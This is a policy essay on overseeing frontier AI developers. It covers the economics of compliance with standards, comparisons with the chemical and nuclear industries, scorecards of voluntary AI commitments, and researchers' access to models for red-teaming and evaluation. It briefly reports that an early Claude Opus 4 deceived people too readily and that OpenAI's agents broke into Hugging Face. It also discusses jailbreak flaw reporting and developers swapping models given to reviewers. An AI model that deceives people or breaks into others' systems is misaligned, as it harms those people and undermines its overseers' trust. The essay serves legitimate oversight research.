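However, no law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so GPT-5.6's delay was formally voluntary. Just Security argued in June that the administration could not create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The arrangement is therefore not licensing in law, although it gives developers much the same incentives. It lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies, such as published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal.

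### What is left for a private body

Supporters of an industry authority can no longer argue that it would be the only body outside the companies testing frontier models. A developer that passed the authority's tests could still face a Commerce Department review, so it could pay for two reviews and still not know whether it may release its model.

The authority would be more useful where the government is not involved or has not set requirements. It could write tests for biological risks, set rules for containing models during training, and define what counts as an incident. Publishing its standards would also give developers some protection against arbitrary decisions. A company that had met a public standard, and had an auditor's report to show it, would be in a better position to ask officials, Congress or a judge why its model was still off the market.

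This also changes the argument with the opponents. In the spring they could compare a new body with a fairly free market. Now they have to compare it with officials who can delay a release under rules that no outsider has read, which looks much like the uncertainty Frazier gave as a reason for new governance. The remedy need not be private. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a smaller change, in which officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish a rough threshold, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

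Much of the disagreement between all these camps comes down to four questions of fact:

- Compliance: do companies keep to a standard when nobody can punish them for ignoring it? Cato's preference for voluntary commitments depends on a yes, and Amodei's regulator is a bet on no.
- Access: do outside researchers and testers get the models and information they are promised? A review board, an auditor and a government laboratory are all helpless without them.
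- Independence: can a body judge companies fairly while it relies on them for money, staff and models? A public agency has the further problem of the politicians above it.
- Durability: can a body keep its standards up to date as models change, and survive when a funder leaves or a new government loses interest?

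## Whether companies keep to standards that nobody can enforce

A company often has its own reasons for doing what a standard requires. If an accident with an untested model could ruin a developer, the developer will test the model whether or not anyone tells it to. The harder cases are those in which a rule is expensive to follow and nobody can punish a member for breaking it.

### When breaking a standard pays

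A member that cares only about its own interests keeps to a standard when the penalty it expects, plus the benefits it expects to lose by leaving the body, exceed its gain from breaking the standard. If the body expels every member it catches, the condition is:

p × F + p × B > G

Here G is the gain, p is the chance that the body detects the breach, F is the fine, and B is what membership is worth to the company.

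Suppose a standard requires a 30-day outside review before a developer can release a model. The figures that follow are invented. Each day of sales would bring $4 million in profit, so skipping the review would gain the developer $120 million. If caught, it would pay a $50 million fine and lose its membership, which is worth $100 million because members get early warnings about jailbreaks and some customers buy only from them. The body would notice an open refusal, but the developer could send the reviewers an older, safer model, and it thinks it has an even chance of getting away with that. Its expected loss from cheating is half of $150 million, or $75 million, which is less than the $120 million it would gain.

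| Case | Chance of detection | Fine | Value of membership | Expected loss | Gain | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | $50m | $100m | $75m | $120m | Breaking the standard |
| Better detection | 90% | $50m | $100m | $135m | $120m | Keeping it |
| Larger fine | 50% | $150m | $100m | $125m | $120m | Keeping it |
| More valuable membership | 50% | $50m | $200m | $125m | $120m | Keeping it |
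| Voluntary pledge | 100% | None | $20m | $20m | $120m | Breaking it |
| Better detection, but a rival is about to launch | 90% | $50m | $100m | $135m | $240m | Breaking it |

A company's expected loss from breaking a pledge is the chance of being caught times what it would lose if caught, so even perfect detection does little for a pledge with no fine and few benefits. In the last case, the rival's launch doubles the value of each day. A company may therefore keep to a standard in a quiet month but break it in the middle of a race, when the public most needs it.

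The table assumes that members must give long notice before they leave. If the developer could resign on 31 May, it would pay no fine, lose $100 million in benefits and gain $120 million. Of the changes in the table, only the more valuable membership would stop it, not a larger fine or better detection. FINRA does not have this problem, because a broker that leaves can no longer deal with the public.

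Some people think formal penalties matter less than this. King and Lenox (2000) set out that view in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and then tested it. On this view, executives may fear embarrassment in front of their peers much as they would fear a fine. They may also gain less from breaking the standard because they have come to share the body's values or have learned from other members how to comply more cheaply. These informal effects all fit the inequality, so the disagreement is about how large they are. Other industries offer some evidence on that.

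### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

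The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

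King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that factories must send to the federal government. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a typical plant of the same size and type would emit in the same year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

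Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, with faster cuts after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

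King and Lenox were careful about the claim that members did worse. When they compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak, though, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on emissions is fairly strong, but the evidence that it slowed them down is much weaker. The study did not measure accidents or transport safety, which the codes also covered.

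The presence of dirtier companies illustrates a risk for any body that admits members on the strength of a promise. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label, and if outsiders can't tell members apart, it benefits from the good members' reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this as adverse selection, the economic term for when a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes. Their results suggested that a programme can avoid the problem if members believe it will expel them for misconduct.

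The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the 2010 spill, cited a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care. The analysis credited the programme's success to peer pressure, saying that executives from leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to adopt the codes and follow them. This may well have happened, but a company could adopt every code and still set itself easy targets. King and Lenox measured the factories' emissions rather than their adoption of the codes.

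The industry seems to have concluded that a soft approach was not enough. According to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had by then replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later described effective programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often have outsiders check compliance, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules.

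### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like Responsible Care, it is an industry's response to a disaster that damaged every company's reputation. But INPO inspects its members, and a bad result can cost them money.

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. At the time of the oil spill, according to the National Commission, each review team had about 20 people, a third of them on loan from other power companies for that inspection, and spent two weeks at the plant. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1 and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

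Once a year, INPO's president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone, and a former executive compared that grade to an Academy Award. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how INPO also monitors plants between inspections and how managers can compare their own plant's data with the rest of the industry's.

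Two outside organisations give the grades more force. The first is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers plant owners for damage to their own property. It charges less for plants with top grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably lose its cover. All the companies licensed to build or run commercial reactors in the United States have remained members of INPO, which now has 22 members.

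The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to close. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, but if it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told. According to INPO's account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it first takes a problem to the member's chief executive, then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the member.

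The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures combine. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. Peer pressure alone had not worked, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it. The industry's criticism helped to remove the people responsible, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

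American reactors have become much safer and more reliable since 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns are far less common, and the typical plant now produces more than 93% of the power it could. The commission thought INPO appeared to have helped. Nobody can say by how much, because every company joined, leaving none to compare the members with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement must be due to the regulator.

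It is also hard to know which pressure matters most. INPO lists the personal involvement of chief executives first among the reasons for its success. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners in effect insure one another and could each have to pay for a competitor's accident. Insurance premiums and the NRC itself may also explain it. In terms of the inequality, INPO detects violations well, its penalties are heavy, and companies can hardly do without membership. Its members also had less to gain by neglecting safety, because regulation limited competition between them. INPO is therefore good evidence that industry inspection can work with a regulator and an insurer behind it, but poor evidence that it would work without them.

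### How AI companies have scored

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for checking whether companies kept them. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

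In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

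The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders' reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented sharing information with the government.

These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company may score zero on security because its security is weak, or because its security is strong and it keeps the details private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a silent company hasn't necessarily broken its word. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents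 the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no products that generate either.

The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which any company selling a product would do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the worse performers joined. The Forum may have helped its members improve, but they are also among the largest developers and have the staff to write detailed documents. Also, Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the members joined.

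One promise in the Seoul Commitments of May 2024 was easy to check. Sixteen companies, and four more that signed later, agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and the original 16 had until February 2025 to do it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded those 16 against the deadline. None got better than a B- and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 of the 20 as having published a framework. Most of the companies therefore published what they had promised, even though they faced no threat of punishment. But publishing a document is a much smaller burden than delaying a product, so fairly good compliance was to be expected here.

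It is harder to tell whether the companies follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores are natural for such a young field. More seriously, they found that the promises were often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is as vague about staff and money as it is about testing, specifying only "sufficient resources".

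The newest broad scorecard, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future systems, where no company scored above a D+. The experts also criticised four leading developers for weakening earlier promises to pause.

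This grade covers safety practice in general, and adherence to the Seoul Commitments is only one of its 37 indicators. Two others measure whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a company could reasonably decline to do either. The institute also states that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. King and Lenox relied on self-reported data too, but the law required chemical companies to report their emissions in the same units and for every plant. AI researchers have no comparable record of what developers do before a release.

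### How far the comparison carries over to AI

It should help a standards body that so few companies can build frontier models. Economists have long thought that small groups cooperate more easily, partly because one large member may value the result enough to contribute more than its share. The heads of the leading AI companies are few enough to meet in person, as nuclear executives do, and each would notice if another released a model without a review. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a disaster that turned the public against the technology would threaten their whole business, whereas Google and Meta could fall back on advertising. In the chemical industry, too, companies that made little besides chemicals were more likely to join the standards programme.

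A small group can still compete fiercely. The companies that created INPO mostly supplied electricity to their own regions and did not lose customers when a reactor closed for repairs. An AI developer that waits a month can lose customers to a rival that does not. Having few competitors may therefore make a breach both easier to see and more profitable.

Harm from AI can be hard to trace. Investigators can tell which nuclear reactor leaked, but if a criminal uses three models to plan an attack, and one of them is an open model running on a private computer, they may never learn which one made the difference. Developers then have less reason to fear blame, and insurers have less information for setting premiums. Some accidents are easier to trace, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a norm-setting body can't count on that.

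A standard can avoid the tracing problem by regulating what companies do before anyone is hurt. For example, there is a record of whether a developer submitted its model for review 30 days before release. But the body could end up with another Responsible Care, in which every member follows the procedure and the results don't improve. To prevent this, it would need to check that the reviewers received the same model as the public and that the company fixed the problems they found.

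Confidentiality is another difference. When the National Commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, it noted that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do and might not want competitors' inspectors to see it. AI developers have at least as much confidential technology to protect. The commission still thought such a body was worth trying if it supplemented government regulation. Its co-chair Bill Reilly had said the same in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

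AI developers have no mutual insurer that could withdraw their cover. The US government has already kept models off the market, so it could play the NRC's role, but the threat of being blocked supports a standard only if companies can escape it by meeting the standard. At Peach Bottom, the owner knew what INPO and the NRC wanted it to fix. As long as the US government's criteria are secret, a developer can't know whether passing an outside review would change how officials treat it.

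On balance, the evidence from other industries counts against relying on unenforced standards where compliance is expensive. The chemical study is good but covers a single programme with loose codes. The nuclear case suggests that inspection can work, but it is little guide to whether inspection works without penalties. Where obligations cost little, such as publishing a framework, pressure from peers and the public seems to get most companies to comply.

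### What would settle the question

To find out whether companies keep to standards that nobody can enforce, researchers need a record of what companies did when complying was to their disadvantage. Another scorecard based on company documents would not settle the question. Outside reviewers could keep this record by noting, for every frontier release, the date they received the model, whether it was the version later sold, which serious problems they found, and whether the developer fixed them before the release.

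Researchers could then compare members with non-members, and each member with its own behaviour before it joined. The most informative releases would be those made just after a rival launched a competing product. If members of a body without penalties still submitted the right model on time and waited for the result, Cato's faith in voluntary commitments would look justified. If reviews became shorter or stopped whenever a rival launched, Amodei would have a strong argument for a regulator. The Joint Commitment of September 2026, which has no announced enforcement, could provide the first test if the auditors' findings become public.

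With so few developers, collecting enough releases for a statistical comparison might take several years, but a single case could still be quite informative. Suppose a reviewer found a dangerous flaw, a competitor launched the next day, and the developer still delayed its model for a month to fix the flaw, though it faced no penalty for releasing the model on time. Outsiders would learn about this only if the reviewer were free to publish the dates, so a new body should write that freedom into its contracts before the first review.

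## Whether outside researchers get the access they are promised

A reviewer can report on a developer's conduct only if the developer gives the reviewer access. The closest real trial of a board that arranges such access is Social Science One, which a group of academics set up in 2018 to review proposals for research on Facebook's data. Charitable foundations provided money, and Facebook publicly promised to cooperate. Researchers waited 19 months for the main dataset, which later turned out to contain a serious error.

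### Social Science One and Facebook's data

A company that lets academics study its data usually wants some control over what they publish, and academics who accept that control lose much of their credibility. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) proposes avoiding this by dividing the academics into two groups. A commission of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data the company had and help decide what to release. In return, they would give up the right to publish research based on what they saw. Other researchers would then apply for the data and could publish their results without the company's approval.

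With Facebook, the plan had four steps:

1. The commission and Facebook agreed on a subject, the effects of social media on democracy and elections, and on a dataset.
2. Researchers sent in proposals and other academics reviewed them. Social Science One called this "peer pre-review" and hoped it would also shorten the time to publication.
3. Eight foundations with differing political outlooks paid for the research, so nobody had to take Facebook's money.
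4. Facebook prepared the data, protected its users' privacy and gave the successful applicants access.

Under Social Science One, Facebook could not choose the researchers. In that respect the program was stronger than the review board Liang and colleagues later proposed for AI, where the developer would have the final say. But the program's fourth step depended on Facebook.

Expectations were high when the call for proposals opened in July 2018. Harvard's *Mining Facebook data for science* (2018) compared the news to an early Christmas for social scientists. By April 2019 the organisers had chosen about 60 researchers, but Facebook still had not finished the dataset. It was worried about European privacy law and about someone identifying people in the data. Meanwhile it offered lesser tools, such as one for tracking popular public posts. Social Science One acknowledged that the data was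 not what Facebook had promised.

In August 2019 the funders gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the full dataset, or they would start to wind the programme down. Facebook missed the deadline. The threat may have hurried the company along, but it was an odd way to put pressure on Facebook, because withdrawing the grants would have hurt the researchers much more than the company.

The full dataset arrived in February 2020 and covered 38 million web links, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *Scholars Access to 38 million URL Social Media Dataset* (2020). It gave figures for how many people had seen, clicked on and shared each link. Facebook had added small random errors to the figures to hide any one person's behaviour. These errors hardly matter for a link with 30,000 clicks, but they can obscure the true figures for a group of 30 people, so the data was of little use for studying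 small groups.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed posts, and the numbers did not match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out of the dataset about half of its American users, whose political leanings it could not detect, so researchers had unknowingly been studying only the more political half.

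Social Science One was responsible for some of these failures. It invited proposals before anyone had settled whether Facebook could lawfully release the data, and it could not penalize the company for delays. A better board could have dealt with the legal questions first and saved researchers a year of waiting. Omitting users from the data was Facebook's mistake. Researchers saw only the finished figures, so they could not have noticed the gap without a second source to compare them with, and peer review of the proposals could not have caught it either.

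In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) thought an independent third party was reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but might not suit every kind of data. AI models are easier to share in one way, because a developer can let somebody query a model without first preparing records about millions of people. But a developer could still make an error like Facebook's, and a researcher who studies a model on the developer's machines cannot easily tell whether it is the same version, with the same filters, that the public uses.

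### What developers offer in 2026

AI developers seldom break promises of deep research access, mainly because they make few of them. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a programme that gives free API credits to people who work on AI safety and alignment. Anyone can already open an API account, so the programme makes research cheaper but gives no deeper access to the model. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it could not extend the programme to nonpublic or experimental models. In a separate scheme for scientists who want to use its models in their own fields, Anthropic chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion".

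OpenAI has a network of outside "red teamers", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes how OpenAI vets applicants, commissions the work and decides who does what. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This is a sensible way to hire testers, but it leaves little room for a researcher with a question that OpenAI has not thought of or does not want to ask.

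In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Other applicants sometimes heard nothing. This evidence came from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem was. Companies could easily disprove the impression by publishing their acceptance figures.

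Independent evaluators who test models before release get more access. Anthropic names METR among the organisations that have tested its models, along with the British and American government institutes. METR's reports show how much the terms can vary. In spring 2025 METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and described its evaluation as relatively short. That summer it had about four weeks with GPT-5, close to the 30 days in Hassabis's proposal, and could read the model's full reasoning, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model.

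In return for deeper access, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5 report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and said that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the findings. An evaluator that refused those terms would have kept more freedom to publish but might have learned less.

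Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings from outside researchers. In May 2025 Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. The public learned of this advice because Anthropic chose to publish it in its own report on the model. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed.

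The main routes to a model differ mostly in who controls them:

| Route | Who chooses the researcher | What the researcher gets | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| API account | Nobody, though the developer awards any free credits | The public version | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Red-team network | The developer | Whatever the developer assigns | Depends on the contract |
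| Pre-release evaluation | The developer | An unreleased version, usually for a few weeks | The two sides negotiate |
| Open weights | Nobody | A full copy to run and alter | The researcher |

A few weeks of access is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to develop a new test after noticing something odd, or to retrain the model and see what changes. Researchers can do both with open-weight models, but their findings may not apply to a closed model that another company built differently.

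### Protection for researchers and shared flaw reports

Most outside research uses products that anyone can buy, and the company's own rules often obstruct it. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to try. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. One artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator copied existing pictures lost several accounts, along with hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

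A company could also sue researchers under American law, which allows civil cases against someone who gets into a computer system without permission or breaks through a technical lock on copyrighted material. The legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would rule out such claims against researchers who followed its rules, one of which was to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. A company's promise does not bind prosecutors, so the proposal also asked governments for clear guidance on criminal law.

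In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise on those terms does little to protect a researcher whose findings embarrass the company, since that is when the company is most tempted to see bad faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted courts to make that judgment instead. They also wanted researchers to be able to appeal against a suspension, and companies to answer requests for access within a fixed time and give reasons.

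*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors in March 2025, proposes a way to report flaws that affect several companies. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. Suppose a student finds a phrasing that makes five chatbots explain how to make a nerve agent. She can look for the right contact at each company, tell only the contact she already knows, or post the trick online and hope the companies see it before a criminal does. Under the proposal, she would fill in a standard form describing the flaw, the model versions and how to reproduce it. A coordination centre would pass the report to every affected company and help to agree on a publication date. The companies would run disclosure programmes that covered safety flaws as well as ordinary security bugs.

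The Frontier Model Forum already passes warnings of this kind between its six members, but the student does not belong to it. A coordination centre would also reach developers outside the Forum. The centre would attract hackers, because it would hold working attacks on everybody's models.

Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 plan. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope stayed unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding bugs, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to HackerOne, it covers probing a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways round its safeguards. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers and to support them if somebody else does. But adoption is optional, and a company can choose HackerOne's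 older promise, which covers only conventional security research.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find, and asks them to give notice and coordinate the timing. It also expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule works well for software bugs, where one successful break-in is enough proof, but it fits safety research badly because measuring how often a model gives dangerous help may take thousands of attempts.

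### What the Transparency Index measures

Outsiders can also study the companies without asking for access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they tell the public, using 100 yes-or-no questions. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about how a company built its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies, seven of which sent in reports. The researchers then compiled reports on six more companies from public documents.

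Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then dispute its score or disclose more, and this stage raised the average by almost ten points. Companies that reply therefore have an advantage over those that don't.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The paper lists this drop first among its key findings. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46 (though the paper gives 43 in one place), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35.

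That drop is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the rest stricter, so a company could score lower without disclosing less. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less cooperative. In 2024, 74% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

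A few of the questions deal directly with access. Five of the 13 companies explained how outside researchers could get free credits, and five named the organisations they had hired to assess risks. Google, Meta and xAI were among those that named none. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores measure only disclosure. A company earns the point for credits only by describing its procedure, regardless of how many researchers receive credits.

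### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Sometimes the developers' own researchers discover something they cannot safely tell outsiders. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about such a case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on online. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

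Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two decisions suggest a reasonable rule, which is to publish attacks that don't yet threaten any system in use and withhold those that do. But nobody has written that rule down, and another developer might decide differently.

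The companies had good reason to hold the December findings back. A software maker can often fix a bug within the usual 90 days, but replacing a flawed method of encryption across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses in the first half of 2027. Many organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer.

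Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in *Fortune* that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her to defend continuing their research after The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause it. Her argument also implies that hiding the method is useful only for a limited time, since others may find the same weaknesses. The people who maintain the world's software need to know enough to use that time well.

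A standing board would probably also have decided to withhold the methods, but it could have improved on what happened, for instance by arranging independent confirmation. According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, but readers have to take this on the word of the two companies and a government that has worked closely with them. A board could have had three or four university cryptographers ready, with confidentiality agreements already signed, to check the mathematics and say publicly whether they agreed. A week of conflicting warnings had rattled the markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and a judgment from people with no stake in either company might have calmed them sooner.

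A board could also have set conditions for publication. The statement gives no date or event after which the methods will become public, so academic cryptographers do not know when they can check them or look for related flaws. A board might have promised a review every six months, or publication once the most important systems had moved. It could then have applied the same terms to the next developer that found something similar.

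A board would add to the number of people who knew the secret, and a spy could bribe or hack any of them. A board that needed three weeks to arrange a meeting would also be no use in an emergency. It would therefore have to be small and choose its experts in advance. Some of them would probably need security clearances, which would make it harder to include foreign cryptographers. The US government might also forbid the companies to tell the board anything.

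### How to tell whether a body widens access

The figure that a new access body will most want to publish is the number of proposals it has approved. Social Science One shows why that is not enough, because its researchers had approval long before they had the data. A body should instead follow each request from application to published study. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage | Researchers remaining |
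|---|---|
| Applied for access beyond the public version | 200 |
| The body recommended approval | 120 |
| The developer agreed | 50 |
| Access began within three months | 30 |
| Published results | 20 |

This body could report that it approved 60% of applicants, yet only 10% of them published anything. The table also shows that the body turned down 80 applicants and that the developer then refused 70 of the 120 the body had recommended. More reviewers would not help those 70. The body should record what kind of access each researcher asked for and what they got, since a developer can claim to have agreed to a request for weights when it offered only API credits. It should also record whether the developer asked for changes to the paper.

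Even a good record at every stage would not prove that the body had made a difference. Some of the 20 researchers might have got access anyway because they already knew somebody at the company. If the same dozen universities held most of the places before and after the body began its work, it would have made access more orderly without extending it to many new institutions. To test its effect, the body could hold a lottery when there are more good proposals than places, then see how many of the losers got similar access by some other route. If nearly all of them did, the body would be adding very little.

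Researchers also need to know they are studying the right model. They could send the same few hundred questions to the version they were given and to the public one, and compare the answers. That would catch a crude substitution, much as Giglietto discovered Facebook's missing users by comparing two sources. It would work less well for an unreleased model, which has no public version to compare it with. The developer would then have to keep a record of exactly what it supplied and let an auditor check it against the version it later released.

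Wan and colleagues found that Amazon and IBM already publish roughly how many people they give special access to, divided into universities, companies, non-profits and governments. This weakens any objection by companies that figures about access are confidential.

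## Whether a body can be independent of the companies it depends on

If a body publishes how often each developer refused it access, the developer that refused most often may cooperate even less the next year. The body will probably depend on that company for money and expertise as well as access to models, and each kind of dependence can influence its decisions differently.

Companies that fund a body influence it mostly through what its staff expect them to do. If an authority gets a third of its budget from each of three developers, its director knows that a developer whose model fails a test will soon decide how much to contribute next year. She can avoid a dispute by choosing an easier threshold before testing starts. No developer has to threaten her, and outsiders see only that every model passed.

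The influence of expertise is harder to notice. Most people who can test the strongest models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or hope to. An evaluator who wants a job at a developer has a reason to judge its models leniently. A former employee who doesn't want to return may still have learned there which dangers are worth measuring, and so overlook the same things as former colleagues. A rule about conflicts of interest would not catch that, because the evaluator has no conflict to declare.

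A company can retaliate fastest by limiting access to its models. It can give a critical evaluator one week with its next model instead of four and blame a tight schedule. A rich donor could end the authority's need for the companies' money but could not make them hand over a model.

### A plan to separate the money

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an analysis of these problems on 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, thought that a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but that five questions about it remained unresolved:

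1. Independence. Can a body judge companies fairly when they pay for it?
2. National security. Its tests would produce findings that are themselves secrets, which no FINRA examination has ever done, and foreign spies would want to break in. If the intelligence agencies took over, it would become a branch of theirs without the usual safeguards. If they stayed away, nobody might examine the most dangerous capabilities.
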